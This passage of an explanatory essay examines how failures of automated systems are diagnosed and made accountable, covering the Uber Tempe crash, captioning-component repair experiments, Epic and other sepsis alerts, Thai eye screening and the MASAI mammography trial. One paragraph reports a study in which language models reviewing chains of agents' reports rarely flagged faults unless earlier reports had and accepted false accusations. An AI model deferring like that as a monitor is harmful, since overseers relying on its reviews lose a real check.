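Stronger evidence supports leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking on. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle and no reaction from the driver. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which its system was designed to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed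 course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Before Uber could leave the system on, it had to move its own radars to another frequency and settle which system's braking commands took priority. It did both after the crash.

Of the single changes that might have altered the outcome, an attentive operator has the strongest support. The streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which they found would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

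The operator's inattention had causes too. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely checked the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped sending a second employee in each car. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

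Several different changes might therefore have saved her, and physics alone does not determine which missing safeguard to call *the* cause or who should answer for the death. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) treats accountability as a separate question, on the grounds that only people and organizations can be accountable. In its model of the crash, these are Uber, Volvo and the operator. It adds that manufacturers may like having a human in the loop because they are then not clearly accountable for the technical system's wrong decisions.

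### Repairing a component and rerunning the system

It is hard to tell from one crash which repairs matter in general. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on a photo-captioning system with three trained components.

1. A detector looks at the image and lists words for what it finds, each with a score.
2. A language model turns the words into the 500 likeliest captions, without seeing the image.
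3. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best one.

For 1,000 images, the researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, for example by deleting objects that were not in the picture. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the final captions. This let them measure how much a better component would improve the captions before anyone had built it.

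Without repairs, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Repairing the detector raised this to 68.0%, the language model to 59.3%, and the reranker to 73.6%. Repairing all three gave 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. The reranker had an advantage in this test because people repaired it by choosing the final caption, and people then judged the result.

Some repairs did not improve the captions. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list, such as "holding" or "riding", left 57.1% of captions satisfactory. That was seven fewer in 1,000 than before, a difference that could be chance. The language model often could not build a sensible sentence from the corrected words, and once wrote about a woman holding an office. In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing the computer from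 the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead.

Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, and they point out that two entangled components may need repairing together before the output improves. Entanglement seems to have had little effect on their totals, since the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and the joint gain was 29.1. Over many images, the components behaved almost independently, even though particular captions depended on a combination. That approximation is perhaps good enough for a designer deciding where to spend next year's budget, but an investigator explaining a single failure can't rely on it, since that failure may be one of the exceptions.

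The method requires intermediate outputs that people can read and correct, and it measures the effect of perfect repairs, which engineers rarely achieve. The full set of repairs cost only $1,850. In principle, the same design would work for the Tempe car. One could replace the changing labels with a steady "pedestrian", leave the rest of the software alone, and rerun the recorded drive. Volvo's simulation came close to this for one component, but Uber's tested several changes at once.

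### Having components check one another

Repair experiments find the faulty part after a failure. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) proposed an architecture for finding it while the car is driving. Software first translates each subsystem's output into simple statements, such as "the object is moving". Each subsystem's monitor then tests the statements against common-sense rules and outputs a verdict with reasons. When the verdicts conflict, a program called the synthesizer selects which subsystem to rely on, using a ranked list of priorities that puts passenger safety first.

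Gilpin tried this on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The monitor for the vision system rejected its output, because one object can't be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. The lidar monitor accepted a report of a large moving object, and the monitor for steering and brakes confirmed that the car was traveling fast and straight. The synthesizer discounted the vision output, relied on the lidar report and recommended that the car "veer and slow down". It also listed its reasons, which an investigator could later query.

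This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Gilpin worked from the preliminary accident report, which did not specify which sensor had produced the changing labels, and attributed them to vision. The final report shows that they came from lidar. In the real car, the monitor would therefore have rejected labels from lidar, the subsystem that the synthesizer later relied on. Part of the idea still holds, because Gilpin counts a subsystem's detection of *something* at that spot as evidence even when its labels are rejected, and the car did have the pedestrian's position.

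The rule for threats is a bigger problem because it covers any large object that is moving and close to the car, whether or not their paths will cross. A car passing in the next lane would count as a threat. Uber had added its delay to avoid false alarms, and this rule would produce many of them. In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin acknowledges that several reasonable actions may each have a convincing explanation, and suggests simulating the consequences of each before choosing.

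*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) later extended the approach beyond cars. It distinguishes the internal explanations that subsystems give one another from the system-wide explanation that people read, which software assembles from the internal ones. The system-wide explanation can only be as good as the underlying checks. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested language models in a comparable role, reviewing reports from chains of agents belonging to different companies. The models rarely reported a fault unless an earlier report had, and they accepted a substantial fraction of false accusations. Gilpin's monitors use fixed rules, so they need not share this weakness, but a layer that mostly passes on what it receives adds little accountability.

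Connected models can also give conflicting outputs when none of them is broken. Hong and Fan (2024), in *Reconciling Explanations in Multi-Model Systems through Probabilistic Argumentation*, treat each model's output as a rule with a probability and look for overall probabilities that satisfy all the rules. In their made-up medical example, one model gives a 70% chance that a patient's brain scan is abnormal, and another gives a 60% chance that a cognitive test is abnormal. A third model diagnoses early Alzheimer's disease with a probability of 60% if the scan is abnormal and 50% if the test is abnormal.

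These four numbers don't determine how likely the disease is, because they don't include how often the two abnormalities occur together. The probability could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Hong and Fan let the user choose either end of the range, or a compromise that assumes as little as possible about the missing information. The width of the range usefully shows a doctor how much the models leave undecided. But the method assumes that every model's probability is correct, so it could not have found the fault in the Tempe car, whose software misidentified what it detected.

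### A repaired robotaxi under investigation

In a recent case, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Its recall filing reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software by November 17, 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

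The timing of the incidents is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the repair failed. Nearly a year had passed since the update, and if the cars drove more or schools reported more carefully in that time, the count could rise even if the cars had improved. A better test is whether the cars illegally passed a smaller share of the stopped buses they encountered after the update than before it.

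Practice has improved in at least one respect since Tempe. Uber's evidence for its repaired software was its own simulation of one crash, whereas NHTSA is judging Waymo's repair by how whole cars behave on public roads. That behavior matters more now that robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat to step in. But a count of illegal passes can't show whether a car missed the school bus, misread the stop arm, or detected both and then planned the wrong maneuver. Waymo may even have repaired a component successfully and seen little change on the road, just as workers' corrections to the activities in the captioning system made little difference. To find out, investigators would need a timeline like the one from Tempe for each incident, and would need to rerun the incident with the old and new versions of each component.

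## Sepsis alerts in hospitals and what to do with a score

A robotaxi carries out its own decisions, but most hospital risk models only issue a warning. A nurse or doctor then has to work out what the warning means and what to do about it.

One common warning is for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis a year in the US, and cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The first treatments, mainly antibiotics and fluids, are routine, but it is hard to know who needs them. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead a 2021 test of one sepsis alert, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain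 about sepsis afterwards, but it is often unclear "when it's unfolding".

### From the patient record to the bedside

Suppose Ruth, a 71-year-old in hospital with a broken hip, develops a fever. Her hospital uses the sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the current version of the model turns her age, diagnoses, test results, vital signs and medications into a score between 0 and 100. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, other software alerts the staff the hospital has chosen, perhaps the nurse on Ruth's ward.

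The nurse examines Ruth and either dismisses the alert or calls a doctor. The doctor decides whether to order antibiotics, blood cultures (which show whether bacteria are in the blood) and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. Someone then has to give Ruth any drugs the doctor orders. An early prediction doesn't help her if the alert reaches a nurse who is busy elsewhere, or if the antibiotics sit in the pharmacy for two hours.

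A feature attribution might tell the nurse that Ruth's temperature and pulse had raised the score, which she could have guessed from the chart. To act on the alert, she needs to know:

- what the score predicts, which could be sepsis under a particular definition, death, or a transfer to intensive care
- over what period, since "within four hours" and "at some point during this stay" call for different responses
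- how often an alert is false, and how often a patient without an alert has sepsis anyway
- what to check at the bedside, which for sepsis means signs of infection and of newly failing organs
- who must act, and by when.

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed putting such guidance on a one-page "Model Facts" label, laid out like a food or drug label. The idea came from a near miss with a model their colleagues had built to predict death in hospital, so that staff could discuss the goals of care early with high-risk patients. In a meeting, somebody asked whether it could also be used to choose patients for intensive care.

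The question reminded the team of an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. These patients did die less often, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of their low scores would take away the treatment that had made the scores low. A feature attribution would have shown, correctly, that asthma lowered the score, but not that intensive care was the reason.

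The example label is for a sepsis model and lists the model's version, the hospital it is for, and its accuracy among that hospital's patients. It warns staff not to use the score outside the settings where someone has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against letting the score assign treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a draft that needed rigorous testing, so it is better evidence of what clinicians should know than of whether reading it will change what they do.

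### The Epic alert at Michigan Medicine

Singh and his colleagues published what they called the first independent test of Epic's original sepsis model in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they studied 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.

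The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at this threshold the model had a *sensitivity* of 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients who had sepsis. Its *specificity* was 83%, meaning that it left 83% of patients without sepsis unflagged. Because most patients don't have sepsis, this specificity still produces many false alerts. The table applies both rates to 1,000 admissions, with the share of sepsis rounded to 7%.

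| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or 13%, are true. The researchers reported 12%, and the difference comes from rounding the share of patients with sepsis to 7%. With the exact share of 6.6%, the calculation gives 12% and also reproduces their finding that the model flagged 18% of patients. Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 13 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. The absence of an alert is not very informative either. Of the 819 unflagged patients, 47 (nearly 6%) have sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

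Many of the true alerts also concerned patients doctors were already treating. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began, or about five per 1,000 admissions. Roughly one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment was late. Of the septic patients the model missed, 60% got antibiotics in time.

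The period over which sepsis is counted matters as much as the error rate. A clinician who responds only to each patient's first alert, and counts sepsis at any later point in the stay, has to examine about eight patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, which does not fit the 12% figure.) A clinician who uses the same model and threshold but re-examines a patient every time the score is high, looking for sepsis that will develop within four hours, has to make 109 checks per case.

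Epic's documents reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Singh did not say that Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so its model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites another comparison, in which the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before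 anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Epic objected that Michigan's threshold was low. It said that threshold would suit a rapid response team, a mobile group of specialists who can check many patients, but that ward nurses and attending physicians would do better with a higher one. Epic was right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alert. But raising the threshold can't catch more sepsis cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at Michigan's threshold.

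Epic also denied that the model was secret, since customers' administrators could see its full formula and inputs. This is a good reason to think that better access to the model would not have solved the problem. The original model was a form of regression with fixed weights, about as easy to inspect as predictive models get, but a nurse who knew every weight could still have been unaware that seven out of eight alerts were false.

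### A revised model and a similar alert

In 2022, Epic released a revised version that uses a large set of decision trees, is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model before switching it on. The new version outperformed the original at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients.

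To compare the four systems fairly, the researchers chose a threshold for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis during the visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Septic patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

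If Ruth scores 30, she is far above the threshold in Michigan but below the one at Emory. A nurse who moves from one hospital to the other needs new guidance, even though the screen may look the same.

Michigan's figures also show that a better model can change little for the person who gets the alert. The revised model caught 60% of the cases there, nearly double the share in the 2021 study, but the chance that an alert was true rose only from 12% to 13%. Much of this is due to the base rate, since sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the visits counted in the new study, compared with 7% in the 2021 study. At the 7% rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 21% of alerts would be true. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined their cases and patients differently.

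The last row of the table needs a warning to staff that a missing or early score does not show whether a patient is safe. Epic considers the score unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result came back. At Michigan, they made up three in ten septic patients.

Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first one. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the proportion of false ones remained high. They did not measure whether the revised model saved lives. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the revised model in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

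### Duke's procedure for answering an alert

Duke University Hospital began by asking who would answer the alert. Its earlier warning systems had tired out the staff without improving patients' outcomes. Doctors, nurses, statisticians and engineers therefore worked together to design both the model and the procedure for a new program, Sepsis Watch. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the program, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

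1. Every hour, the model updates each patient's risk of sepsis. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* gives the period as the next four hours. Separate software checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the criteria.
2. A nurse from the rapid response team sees the patients on a tablet, with a black card for anyone who meets the criteria and a red one for anyone at high risk.
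3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every patient with a black or red card.
4. The doctor reviews the case independently. Nobody goes on the treatment list unless the doctor confirms that the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
5. The nurse tracks which tests and treatments are due within three and six hours, and phones the bedside nurse about any that are outstanding.

The team chose the threshold partly to suit the nurse's workload and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases before the launch to check that the threshold made sense. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk.

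Duke's clinical leaders gave low priority to explaining the model. Sepsis has many causes but largely the same treatment, so they reasoned that knowing which inputs had raised a score would seldom change what the doctor did next. That seems sound for treatment decisions, but an explanation could still help a nurse notice a mistyped temperature.

Some of the most useful fixes after the launch did not involve the model. At first, the rapid response nurse called the nurse in charge of admissions, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team changed the procedure so that the rapid response nurse called the patient's bedside nurse directly. Testing the model's accuracy could not have revealed this problem. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees, which is more than many hospitals could spare.

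Duke's program is a good example of building guidance for use into a job, but it is less clear whether patients benefited, because the paper gives results only from before the launch. At that time, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with improving these treatment rates, but the percentages it quotes are the ones from before the launch.

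### Prompt confirmation and survival

There is more evidence on survival for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one community hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria.

A study published in 2022 followed 590,736 patients monitored by the TREWS sepsis alert system at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, after adjustment for recorded differences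 between the patients.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with the rest. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, so clinicians may have confirmed alerts promptly more often for patients who were already likely to do better.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 100 have a confusing mixture of illnesses. Ten percent of the obvious cases and 25% of the confusing ones die, however quickly anyone reacts to the alert. Doctors promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. Among the 120 patients with prompt confirmation, 18 die (15%). Among the other 80, 17 die (21%). Prompt confirmation seems to save about six lives per hundred patients, even though we assumed it has no effect on deaths.

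Adjustment can remove this error only if the records contain what made those cases confusing. A quiet shift or an unusually good nurse could also lead to both faster confirmation and better care overall. The study could instead understate the benefit if doctors rush to the sickest patients and those patients die more often. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* calls the association clinically relevant but raises the same concern about confounding.

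Randomized studies avoid the problem, and the few on sepsis alerts mostly show faster treatment. One, with 598 emergency patients, tested a flag in the patient's record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days instead of 22.5). In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. Both trials tested an alert together with the staff's response to it, so they are good evidence that the combination can work, but they don't show how much the model contributed.

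The studies that report fewer deaths mostly have weaker designs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert, and found that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Nurses reported telling a doctor about their concern in only about 55% of cases, and in those cases patients got antibiotics sooner. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients and found lower mortality with alerts. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) quotes the reduction in risk as 19%. Some of the alerts in those 22 studies were manual notifications with no model, so the result supports organized responses to sepsis at least as much as it supports machine learning.

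*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with the original Epic model and suggests that designing the alert with clinicians was a major reason for TREWS's better results, though it acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, definitions and institutional support. Wong and colleagues also note that TREWS and Sepsis Watch have both reported better accuracy than even Epic's revised model. Hospitals with more careful procedures thus tended to have better models too. Separating the two effects would require giving the same model to two groups of wards with different procedures, and nobody seems to have done this.

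### Showing clinicians what the model looked at

Another possible remedy is to explain the model better, so that clinicians can tell when to ignore it. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. In a randomized study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

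The participants worked through nine written cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They got no help with two cases, a colleague's advice on one, and a model's ratings on six. Some models were reasonably accurate. Others were deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants also received an explanation with each rating and 231 did not. The explanation was a heatmap, a colored overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas that influenced the model.

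Without help, participants were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how much the models raised or lowered that figure, in percentage points. The bottom-right number comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the others come from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| | Rating alone | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
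| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heatmaps recovered at most about two of the 11 points lost, and the researchers concluded that they had not helped clinicians recover from the biased advice. Yet the heatmaps were accurate, marking irrelevant features such as low bone density when a model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Here, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone density, work out that this made its rating worthless, and disregard a rating they had already seen.

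This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients from a bad model, but the study has limits. It used written cases with no lives at stake, and other kinds of explanation might do better. It also had no group that received guidance for use, such as "do not rely on this rating for patients over 80", so it can't show that guidance works better. Somebody also has to discover a bias before they can write guidance about it, and a specialist who reviews hundreds of heatmaps before the hospital buys the model may be better able to find one than a doctor who has five minutes with one patient.

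*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* collects newer results consistent with these. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of what had influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than they did either of two kinds of feature attribution. That may be useful, but trusting a model more helps only when the model is right.

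### When clinicians follow advice too readily

Guidance for use carries its own risk, because busy staff may follow an instruction such as "score above 14: start the sepsis protocol" without thinking about the patient. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine *automation bias*, and clinicians are not immune to it. Jabbour's participants did much worse with a biased model than with none. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement by European radiologists, cites studies of mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays in which incorrect model output led radiologists to incorrect decisions. These experiments tested the effect of wrong advice, but they did not test whether people defer more to a fixed instruction than to a bare score.

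On hospital wards, the opposite problem can be just as serious. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The two findings are compatible because participants in an experiment see only a few cases and have good reason to take the advice seriously, while a nurse who has answered dozens of false alarms learns to dismiss the alerts.

Automatic treatment would do harm at the error rates found in Michigan. For every 1,000 admissions, staff would start treating 158 patients who did not have sepsis to reach 23 who did, most of whom would have received antibiotics in time anyway. Automatic treatment would also distort measurements of the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if there were signs of organ failure and a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If staff placed those orders because of the alert,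 some false alarms would be counted as correct predictions. The researchers acknowledge this risk but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the instruction tells people to do. Examining the patient takes a few minutes, whereas giving antibiotics exposes them to a drug they don't need. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of an alert that called the rapid response team, without waiting for anyone's approval, when a patient was getting worse from any cause. The hospital had more call-outs and fewer deaths. This was again only an association, but it suggests that automating the visit can be reasonable when people still decide on the treatment. Duke similarly required a phone call but left the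 decision to the doctor, and planned to measure overtreatment as well as missed cases.

A hospital that requires doctors to confirm alerts can also check whether confirmation has become a formality. If one alert in eight is true and doctors confirm half of all alerts, they are probably deferring to the score. If they confirm one in fifty, they have probably stopped reading the alerts. A rate close to one in eight would be more reassuring, but someone would still have to review a sample of cases to see whether the doctors were confirming the right ones.

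## Eye and breast screening tested together with the clinic

Researchers have to test a model together with the staff who respond to it to learn whether the combination helps patients. Two teams have done much of this testing in screening, where clinics check large numbers of people who may have no symptoms. Google put a model for diabetic eye disease into Thai clinics, and researchers at Lund University ran a randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden.

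Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. Most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practice, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses at local clinics therefore photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results.

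Google's model could in principle grade a photograph in under ten minutes. On 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai screening program, it missed far fewer patients who needed a referral than human graders did, and raised slightly more false alarms. But that test included only photographs good enough to grade, and in a clinic somebody also has to decide what happens to patients whose photographs can't be graded.

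### Rejected photographs in eleven Thai clinics

Beede's team visited eleven clinics regularly over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about what they expected from the model and, later, about their experience with it. A separate study measured the model's accuracy over the same period. Observation and interviews are good for finding out why a product causes trouble, but they can't establish how common the trouble would be across Thailand or whether patients' sight improved.

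To avoid wrong answers, the product did not grade any photograph below a quality cutoff. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the product rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The study's rules then sent those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard on people who had no car or could not easily miss work. It also frustrated nurses who saw no sign of disease in the rejected photograph, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could take so much of their time and money, NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports, and accuracy figures don't include patients who stay away for that reason.

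The internet connection also caused delays, because the model ran on remote servers. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and connection failures forced some clinics to reschedule appointments. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. With one photograph per eye, uploading ten patients' images would take 20 to 30 minutes, so other delays must have contributed.

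A patient whose photograph the product rejected might reasonably have taken the referral as bad news. A feature attribution could not have corrected this misunderstanding, because there was no diagnosis to explain. The patient needed to know that the picture was too dark or blurred and that the referral followed from a rule.

The team changed that rule during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records, so that patients made the trip only if they needed to. The model also let nurses in these clinics identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. Some nurses had looked forward to using it to back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

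The accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), came out two years later and followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model graded the photographs during the visit, and retina specialists checked every image afterwards as a safety measure. The model caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's vision, and the specialists caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. The model therefore remained accurate outside the laboratory, at least for patients whose eyes the nurses could photograph, since the study excluded the rest.

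The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, counting those with ungradable images or poor vision as well as those with signs of disease. A hospital that must see nearly a third of everyone screened will care about the referral rules at least as much as about the model's error rate. Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several advantages of the model "implied but unproven", including the idea that patients who get an instant result are more likely to go to the hospital. They add that specialist care might not be available when patients do go.

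Thailand's Ministry of Public Health later sponsored a trial that addresses part of this, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*. The registry entry copied by Syfrah (2022) lists its main outcomes as the share of referred patients who follow through on the referral, the system's downtime and failures, and cost. The trial was due to finish in September 2023, but no results seem to be public.

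### How MASAI sorts mammograms

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. But many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a procedure in which software decides which mammograms need two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

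1. The software, Transpara 1.7.0, looks for suspicious areas and gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers set the levels so that each should contain about a tenth of all examinations.
2. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those that score 10 go to two, and the second can see what the first decided.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then reads them again with the software's marks on the suspicious areas.
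4. The worklist flags the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.
5. In every case a radiologist makes the final decision, and two radiologists discuss the difficult ones together.

If the software can't produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as they would have without it. This happened to 306 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It takes about a minute of a radiologist's time, whereas under the original Thai rule the patient had to make a journey after a similar failure.

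Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to deliberately bias them. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Other designs hide the software's results at first so that radiologists don't defer to them.

### What MASAI found

The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After a woman's mammogram, the image archive randomly assigned it to the AI procedure or to the usual two readers. Neither the woman nor the staff member who took the images knew the assignment, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

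| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI procedure found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. There were almost no additional false alarms, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other (recalls minus cancers).

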